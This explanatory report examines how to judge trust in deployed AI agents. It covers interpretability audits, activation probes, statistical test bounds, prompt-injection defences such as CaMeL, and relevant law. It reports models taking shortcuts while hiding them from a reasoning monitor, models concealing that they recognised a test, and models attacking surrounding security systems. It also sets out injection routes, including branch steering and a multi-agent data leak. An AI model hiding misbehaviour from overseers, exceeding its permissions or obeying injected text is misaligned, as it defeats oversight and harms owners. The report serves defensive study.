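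inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the removal test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew from 270 million to 27 billion weights, while the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

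The same study casts doubt on Goodfire's headline figure. Goodfire's model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, and to one shared expert that is always on. Tigges and colleagues removed neurons only from the chosen experts. If the shared expert is also counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, compared with the 7.8% in Goodfire's test.

A 2.9% rise in loss may also be less modest than it sounds. Suppose that loss falls with training compute *C* according to

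loss = 1.7 + *k* × *C*^(−0.15),

where *k* is a constant, and that the full model's loss is 2.0. A 2.9% rise takes it to 2.058, the level of a model trained with about 30% of the compute.

Loss is an average, which is a more serious problem for behaviour under attack. If removing the weak activations doubled the loss on one token in a million, the average would rise by about 0.0001%, too little to notice, but attackers look for such tokens. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises a related doubt about Goodfire's results. One original purpose of interpretability was to find problems before anyone encountered them, and the prompts that researchers study may not include those that cause such problems.

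Image models also provide contrary evidence. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, explanations based on individual neurons were less complete and harder to understand than ones based on combinations of neurons. Cammarata attributes similar problems in another old image model to its architecture, so AlexNet may be a poor guide to current LLMs.

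### What readable neurons would give an auditor

If neurons are readable, an auditor can inspect a new model without first training a second network to translate it. Shone and Dunlap tested some of the benefits in a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). Comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had planted, including backdoors (hidden responses to a trigger) and emergent misalignment. A company that fine-tunes an open model for its email assistant could make the same comparison, but a customer who receives only the finished product could not, because they don't have the original model.

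They also examined "unlearning", training that is supposed to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so further training or a well-chosen prompt could bring it back. A model would score low on an ordinary behavioural test whether the knowledge was hidden or removed, but internal evidence can help show which happened.

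Other tools describe a model's internal activity in sentences. Researchers publishing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread gave AI agents such a tool to investigate a deliberately misaligned model. These agents found the root cause of the misalignment more often than agents without the tool, even without access to the data that had caused it. The tool also revealed cases where a model recognised that it was being tested but didn't say so.

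These audits come closest to the prediction test, since the auditor did not know the answer beforehand. But the researchers knew there was something to find, because they had planted it by fine-tuning. A weakness that arose by accident over months of training may be harder to find.

### Activation probes in deployed products

Companies already use internal signals in products, mostly through activation probes. To build one, a developer collects examples of harmful and harmless exchanges, runs the model on them and records its internal activity, *h*. Training then finds weights *w* and a constant *b* that make the score

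*b* + sum over *i* of *w*_*i* × *h*_*i*

high for the harmful examples and low for the harmless ones. In use, the system flags any exchange that scores above a threshold. This costs very little, because the model has to compute *h* anyway.

The threshold determines how many attacks the probe catches and how many honest users it interrupts. The table gives invented but plausible results for three designs, assuming that 100 of a million exchanges are harmful.

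| Design | Harmful exchanges caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Probe with a high threshold | 70 | 100 |
| Probe with a low threshold | 95 | 10,000 |
| Probe with a low threshold, then a larger classifier | 90 | 100 |

With the low threshold alone, fewer than 1% of alarms are real. In the combined design, the larger classifier processes only about 1% of all traffic. It catches 95% of the harmful exchanges it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Anthropic's latest constitutional classifiers use this principle.

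OpenAI has used activation classifiers to detect cyberattacks since GPT-5.6, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). For GPT-6 Astra, it added a separate set of classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task automatically. OpenAI warns that these safeguards will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action, but a task running through OpenAI's API simply stops. An email assistant built on the API would therefore fail at every false alarm. The post gives no false-alarm rate, threshold or description of the training data, so a customer cannot estimate how often that would happen.

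A probe detects a pattern without explaining it, and the model may not use the signal the probe reads. Probes also depend on their training examples, so they may miss new kinds of misuse. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons chosen by their descriptions, without labelled examples, detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually less well than trained classifiers. Such neurons may therefore be most useful for new threats, before anyone has collected examples. Attackers can also look for inputs that a probe misjudges, as they can with any classifier.

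Internal signals have other uses, such as activation consistency training against prompt injections and more efficient sampling of rare failures. Developers can judge both by their results, without fully understanding how the model works.

### Written reasoning as evidence

A model's written reasoning is much easier to read than its neurons, and it often reveals a plan to cheat or break a rule. But the text is also an output, and training can change it without changing the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

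While reviewing an old training run, Google found that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

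If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The unmentioned ones would have risen from about 11 to 46, and the openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A developer who counted suspicious words would have seen an improvement while the number of hidden shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the wording stayed about the same, which supports Google's conclusion that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the percentages may not apply to products. The risk still applies to any developer who trains against what a monitor reads, because that training rewards the model for writing something else.

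Models may also write out less of their reasoning as they improve. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what appears in its reasoning, which nobody knew at its release because the benchmark for this did not yet exist. In the UK AISI replays, the reasoning often did not mention possible harm, even in runs where the model attacked.

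Written reasoning is therefore much better evidence when it reveals a problem than when it does not. If an email assistant writes that it will follow a stranger's instruction, its owner should believe it, but the absence of such a statement is only weak evidence that the assistant won't follow one.

### Right answers by unstable routes

A model could also reach correct answers by an internal process that might easily have gone wrong. In *When Shallow Wins*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) looked for this in Qwen2.5-Math, using 500 school mathematics problems. The version with 7 billion weights answered 305 (61%) correctly, but the team classed only 56 of those answers (18.4%) as products of stable, faithful reasoning. The version with 1.5 billion weights was just as accurate on this sample.

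The classification depends on a score that the team designed. It combines the similarity of internal activity between two runs, the number of sharp changes between layers, and the use of the model's depth. Moving the thresholds by 0.05 can raise the share of all answers classed as faithful from 18% to as much as 26%.

The reported numbers also conflict. The study reports a similarity of about 0.96 between repeated runs. Under its formula, that would give a stability score of at least 0.88, but the reported average is 0.60, below the 0.65 needed to pass. The study reports that correct answers had higher faithfulness scores on average, but also that faithfulness correlated negatively with correctness. These two results cannot both be true of the same data. The 18.4% figure is therefore poor evidence that most correct answers are fragile. A more direct test would be to reword the problems and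 see whether the supposedly unstable answers failed more often.

Another of the study's results illustrates why an explanation needs an intervention to support it. When the team added noise to one layer at a time, accuracy fell most for layers 6 to 9, although internal activity was largest in layers 20 to 28. Activity alone might have suggested that the later layers mattered most to the model's accuracy. The noise experiment used only 50 problems.

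### Whether trust requires knowledge of the insides

Lindsey argues that developers increasingly need evidence from inside the model, because outputs and written reasoning will reveal less as models improve. Investigations of recent incidents have often depended on how a model interpreted its situation when it acted, and its own statements are an unreliable guide to that. Two reasonable behavioural tests can also give conflicting results. In an OpenAI test, models given a very hard task could attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. But UK AISI found that, in its own simulations, Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Knowing what caused the difference would help a developer predict Astra's behaviour in a third setting.

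Some doubt that research on neurons and circuits can supply this knowledge. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that the field has produced little useful insight after more than a decade of work. They note that Google DeepMind decided in March 2025 to give it lower priority, whereas Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. The neuron studies of 2026 weaken this objection because they show much more readable structure than researchers expected, but they have not yet shown that this structure can be used to predict which attacks will succeed.

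Many researchers have adopted a more modest aim. Neel Nanda writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the interpretability team he leads at Google DeepMind now judges its work by measurable progress on safety problems in current models. Anthropic's team has similarly shifted towards research likely to be useful within 6 to 18 months.

Limits on what a system is allowed to do can guard against some risks without any knowledge of how the model works. If an email assistant cannot send anything until its owner approves the message and recipient, a phrase planted in its training data cannot make it forward the mailbox on its own. The same phrase could still make it leave an urgent message out of a summary. No permission setting would prevent that, and the owner would have no reason to test for it, so a better view of the model's internal signals may be the only way to find the problem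 in advance.

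## What would justify trust in a deployed system

An owner can have good reasons to trust a system without being able to see inside its model, but those reasons must support a specific claim. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* argues that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence gathered under those conditions. "Our assistant is reliable" has none of these. A testable claim would be that an email assistant, with a particular model, prompt and set of tools, sends private mail to the wrong person less than once in 100,000 messages of ordinary business correspondence.

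A claim that a deployed system can be trusted has to cover the whole system, because parts that seem to work separately can fail together. Suppose a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The repair is wrong, although no single part has obviously failed.

Rabanser and colleagues explain why such claims are harder to make about agents than about aircraft software. An agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, so a correct outcome is not always a success. It may encounter web pages and requests that nobody anticipated, so there is no fixed mix of tasks for calculating a failure rate. Its tools, data and users also keep changing. An assistant that only sorts mail into five folders avoids most of these difficulties, which is a good reason to trust narrow systems sooner than general ones.

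### What a clean test record proves

Suppose an assistant fails on each message with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it handles *n* messages without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* log(1 − *p*) = log 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, log(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so

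*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

A tester needs about 300,000 trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. If one failure occurs in *n* trials, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the same claim needs about 474,000 trials.

A system has to be much better than its target to pass such a test reliably. If its true failure rate is exactly 1 in 100,000, it has only a 5% chance of getting through 300,000 trials without a failure. Even if its true rate is ten times lower, it has a 26% chance of failing at least once.

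| Claim | Clean trials needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 failure in 1,000 messages | 3,000 | 15 days at 200 messages a day |
| Under 1 failure in 10,000 messages | 30,000 | 5 months at 200 messages a day |
| Under 1 failure in 100,000 messages | 300,000 | 4 years at 200 messages a day |
| Under 1 failure in a billion flight hours | 3 billion hours | 342,000 years for one aircraft |

The last row is aviation's target for catastrophic failures. No manufacturer could fly 3 billion test hours, so certification also relies on evidence about the design, including analysis of how parts might fail and the deterministic behavior of flight software.

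Process control uses a standard called IEC 61508, which sets stricter targets where a failure would do more harm. For a safeguard that acts only when needed, such as an emergency valve, the strictest level allows between one failure in 10,000 demands and one in 100,000. (Rabanser and colleagues give this level as below one in 100,000, which is the lower edge of that range.)

These targets do not transfer directly to language models because the units differ. One failure per 100,000 messages means one failure every 500 days for a person who receives 200 messages a day, but 2,000 failures a day for a company with a million such customers.

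The 3/*n* rule also fails if the trials are not independent. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) treats repeated answers as independent trials but warns that shared server conditions may correlate them, which would make the estimated uncertainty too small. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) adds that outsiders cannot verify independence for a closed model. Repeating the same messages causes a similar problem. If a tester runs 3,000 messages 100 times each and the assistant always treats a given message the same way, the test contains 3,000 independent trials, not 300,000, and the bound is 1 in 1,000.

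Missed failures weaken the bound too. If the judge detects only half of all failures, *n* trials with no detected failures give a bound of 6/*n*.

A bound on the failure rate applies only to the mix of inputs in the test, so it does not hold against an attacker who chooses the inputs. A test of 300,000 ordinary messages has a 97% chance of missing a dangerous phrasing that occurs in one message in ten million, but an attacker who knows the phrasing can use it every time. If the test instead used 300,000 attacks and all of them failed, it would give a bound for further attacks of the same kind, but not for attacks that use a different method.

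### A plan that hostile text cannot change

A developer can instead assume that an injection will sometimes succeed, and limit what the model can do when that happens. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, a system that takes this approach. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains how an email assistant using CaMeL would handle a request to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

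1. A "privileged" model reads the owner's request but no email. It writes a short program that fetches the last email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it without showing it to the privileged model.
3. A "quarantined" model reads the email and returns an address. This model has no tools, and its answer must have the form of an email address.
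4. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with who may read it. Because the address came from an untrusted email, the interpreter treats it as untrusted too.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. In this case, the policy allows mail to addresses that the owner already trusts, and the owner must approve any other.

Now suppose the last email contains a hostile instruction to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger. The quarantined model may follow it, but the model cannot send anything, and the program has no step that forwards the mailbox. At most, the email can make the model return the stranger's address instead of Bob's. Willison's earlier Dual LLM pattern (2023) separated the two models but did not track permissions this way, so the reminder could have gone to the stranger. CaMeL's policy would stop the reminder and ask the owner.

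This protection does not depend on how persuasive the hostile message is, so an attacker gains nothing by trying thousands of wordings against the quarantined model. It does depend on correct software, correct tags and sensible policies. Willison considers the need to write and maintain those policies a serious weakness, because even security specialists find such rules hard to get right.

CaMeL also cannot correct false content. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that sends its owner's schedule to the owner's boss. With a fixed plan, hostile text in a calendar entry cannot add another recipient, but it can change the schedule the boss receives. Hostile text can distort a summary in the same way, because showing the owner a summary is a permitted action.

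The owner's request can create two other gaps. If the owner pastes hostile text from a website into the request, the privileged model treats that text as an instruction. If the owner asks the assistant to do whatever a colleague's email says, the privileged model cannot plan the steps without reading the email.

### What formal proofs cover

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses a proof checker to test designs of this kind. The proofs compare an agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and safeguards but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent counts as secure if an injection lets an attacker learn only what the reference agent would also reveal. An assistant that sends its owner's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting can therefore pass, because the owner chose to disclose the calendar. It fails if an injection also makes it send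 a password reset code.

One theorem shows that withdrawing every tool an injection could use prevents leaks under every plan, provided this happens no later than the agent's first reading of untrusted text and the tools are never restored. The theorem assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call and that the model does not use secrets to decide when to obey. If the plan instead removes the assistant's ability to send mail just after it reads a message, the model may already have obeyed the message.

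Dongol also proves that the protection human approval gives depends on what exactly is approved. If the owner approves a reply but the system records only that the assistant may send one message, an injection can use that permission to send private data before the real reply goes out. If the approval covers the exact recipient and text, the system blocks any other message. A small leak remains if the attacker can observe timing. When the private data happen to match the approved reply, the injected copy goes out one step early, which reveals the match.

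In Dongol's model, tags like CaMeL's protect a simple two-model agent from every attack unless the attacker can see the agent's requests, for example in a log. A version whose plan chose its next step based on a tagged answer did leak. Spotlighting, which only marks untrusted text, fails no matter how the text is marked, because the proof must account for a language model that ignores the marks.

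The proofs cover only leaks. Dongol excludes attacks that make an agent do damage without revealing anything, such as deleting mail. Dongol also excludes agents whose model chooses each action as it goes, so the proofs do not apply to many current agents. Under the definition of security used in the proofs, a system that blocks every action is also perfectly secure.

### The cost in completed tasks

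Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces an agent's ability to complete tasks vary widely. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, where none of 629 attacks succeeded but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. With SecureClaw's design, it completed 59. The comparison may be unfavourable to CaMeL, since the developers of a rival system ran the test with an adapted version of the software.

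*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of agents on 112 multi-step professional tasks. Putting each agent under CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average was 13.4 points. Better models are probably better at writing a complete plan in advance, so the loss may keep shrinking as models improve. But the researchers had turned off all of CaMeL's policies, so these figures don't reflect any blocking or delays the policies would have caused.

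Some of CaMeL's disadvantage comes from missing documentation. An ordinary agent can infer a tool's output format from the output, but CaMeL's planner has to write code for output it has not seen. CaMeL therefore needed an added description of every tool's output format.

Planning ahead is hardest for agents that operate a graphical interface, because the planner cannot see the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner writes alternative branches for what might appear, such as a cookie banner or a login page. An average plan had about 40 branches, compared with four for AgentDojo tasks. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models that plan as they go.

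An attacker can also exploit the plan's branches. A fake cookie banner can lead the agent to click a link to a malicious site, a step the plan allows. The team calls this branch steering. Policies are less useful here than for email because "click at this point on the screen" lacks the clear meaning of "send this message to Bob".

### Later designs and simpler rules

Protecting each agent separately does not protect a system of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent got information about job applicants from a database agent, then told a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. All three ran under CaMeL, but the database contained a prompt injection. The coordinator copied the affected summary into its instructions to the notification agent, which treated everything it received as a trusted request, so it also emailed the data to an outside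 address.

The team sends instructions and data through separate channels, so the receiving agent's planner never reads the data. On a benchmark of fixed attacks, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0% with separate channels. GPT-5.5's rate was 0% even without a defence, so the design of the separate channels supports their use more than these rates do.

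*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole plan before anything runs. CaMeL checks each tool call when it happens, so it may discover a forbidden step only after doing most of the work. CaMeLoT maps every route the program could take and tests each one against rules, such as a rule that the assistant never sends a contract before the owner has approved it. If a route breaks a rule, CaMeLoT gives that route to the planner, which tries to repair the plan. The method simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

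Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a much simpler guide. Unless a person supervises the agent or another reliable check is in place, it should have no more than two of these properties in one session: processing untrusted input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change things or communicate externally. Willison calls a similar combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication the "lethal trifecta".

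The email assistant has all three properties. It could satisfy Meta's rule without supervision by writing drafts but not sending them, or by having access only to the current message. The rule is easy to apply but does not guarantee safety, since an agent with only two of the properties can still cause harm. For instance, an agent without access to private data might read a hostile page and then post something false.

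The table compares the main options for the email assistant.

| Design | What a hostile message cannot do | What it can still do | What the owner gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sending once the assistant reads mail | Make the assistant send anything | Distort a summary | Replies in the same session |
| Fixed plan | Add an action | Change a recipient or the text | Tasks whose steps depend on the mail |
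| Fixed plan with tags and policies (CaMeL) | Add an action or send data to an unapproved recipient | Distort a summary or a permitted message | The same tasks, and time spent on policies |
| Approval of every exact message | Send anything the owner has not approved | Put false content in a draft | Unattended sending |

### Autonomy and human approval

How much evidence an owner needs depends on what the assistant may do alone. Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy. A coding assistant can be useful despite frequent mistakes because a programmer reviews its work, while a customer-service agent's mistakes reach the customer directly. They suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a pilot to real use, but do not propose specific numbers.

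An owner could raise the email assistant's autonomy in stages. At first it only writes drafts. After 3,000 drafts without a serious mistake, the 3/*n* rule puts the rate of such mistakes below 1 in 1,000. That may be enough to let it send routine replies to colleagues, who can easily correct an error, but not to let it send contracts to strangers. Since the drafts come from ordinary use, they provide little evidence about attacks, so the later stages also need limits on recipients or attachments.

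Human approval can reduce the risk at any stage, but less than a simple calculation suggests. If one draft in 1,000 would leak something and a reviewer catches 90% of these, only one draft in 10,000 causes a leak. But the reviewer must read 999 harmless drafts for each dangerous one, and few people stay alert doing this. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers approve unsafe actions. Willison notes that even Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a phishing message when he was jet-lagged.

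Approval is likely to work better if requests are rare and specific. CaMeL's policy can help by letting routine messages through and requiring approval only for unfamiliar recipients. But a person who approves a request based on a summary cannot see what the summary left out.

### Retesting after changes

Evidence about a system can become outdated when the system changes. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends that organisations document every change to a model, prompt, policy, tool or workflow and retest whatever it affects. These changes include upgrades to a newer model, which is sometimes easier to attack than the old one.

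Frequent updates also limit what an owner can learn from experience. If the model changes every two months and the assistant handles 200 messages a day, the owner sees about 12,000 messages per version. Even with no recorded failures, the owner can conclude only that the failure rate is below 1 in 4,000. A supplier with 1,000 similar customers could collect 12 million messages in the same time and support a much stronger claim, but only if customers notice failures and report them.

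Garcia-Lorite and Merino describe a way to detect changes after an update. The tester runs the same task many times on both versions, sorts the answers into categories, and calculates

half the sum over categories of |old share − new share|.

Suppose the old version answers a request 90% of the time, asks the owner 8% of the time and refuses 2% of the time. If the new version's shares are 80%, 10% and 10%, the result is 10%. This measures how much the behaviour has changed but not whether it has improved, so someone still has to read the answers.

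### What the law requires

Current laws require developers to document and report risks but do not set a maximum attack success rate. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026).

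Illinois SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* that the act is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, beginning in 2028. Audits could make a developer's claims more credible, but auditors have no legal robustness threshold to check them against.

California's law mainly covers catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A leaked mailbox would fall far below that threshold. The state laws also regulate the companies that develop advanced models, so they do not directly set rules for how a business tests an assistant built on one.

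The EU AI Act comes closest to a robustness requirement. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist attempts by outsiders to manipulate them, but it doesn't define that level numerically. These obligations were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them. High-risk uses include hiring and credit decisions, but an ordinary email assistant would usually fall outside the category.

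Banking has a longer tradition of checking models, but Garcia-Lorite and Merino note that SR 26-2, the 2026 US guidance on managing model risk, excludes generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing quickly.

### Whether exposed agents should act unattended

Without a legal standard, owners have to decide how much risk to accept. Willison argues that in application security "99% is a failing grade" because attackers look for the remaining 1%. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees. They argue that once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. On this view, a low attack success rate does not justify letting an agent act alone after it has read untrusted text.

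The opposing view treats prompt injection like card fraud, as a loss that companies can measure, reduce and insure. Garcia-Lorite and Merino, who work for a bank and an insurer, give the basic calculation:

expected loss = sum over outcomes of probability × cost.

Suppose an email assistant suffers one successful attack every 250 days, or about 1.5 a year. If each attack costs $200 to fix, the expected loss is about $300 a year, and an assistant that saves its owner ten minutes a day is easily worth it. At $1 million per attack, the expected loss is about $1.5 million a year, which is clearly more than the time saved is worth.

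This calculation is less reliable for attacks than for accidents, because the probability depends on what attackers decide to do. They may ignore an assistant that guards little of value and work hard to break one that can make payments, so a rate measured on the first would be misleading for the second.

Losses may also be hard to insure because they can happen together, which makes them much harder to spread across customers than independent losses. At the same rate, an insurer covering 10,000 assistants would expect about 40 successful attacks a day and could set its prices accordingly. But if the assistants share a model, someone who finds a reliable attack could use it on thousands of them in one day.

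The two views are closest when a system's design limits the damage. If an assistant can write only to approved recipients and spend no more than $20 a day, an error in the measured attack rate can do only limited harm, and unattended use is reasonable for many owners. If it can send any file to anyone, one successful attack could expose the whole mailbox. The case for letting it act alone then depends on an attack rate measured before attackers had a strong reason to target it.
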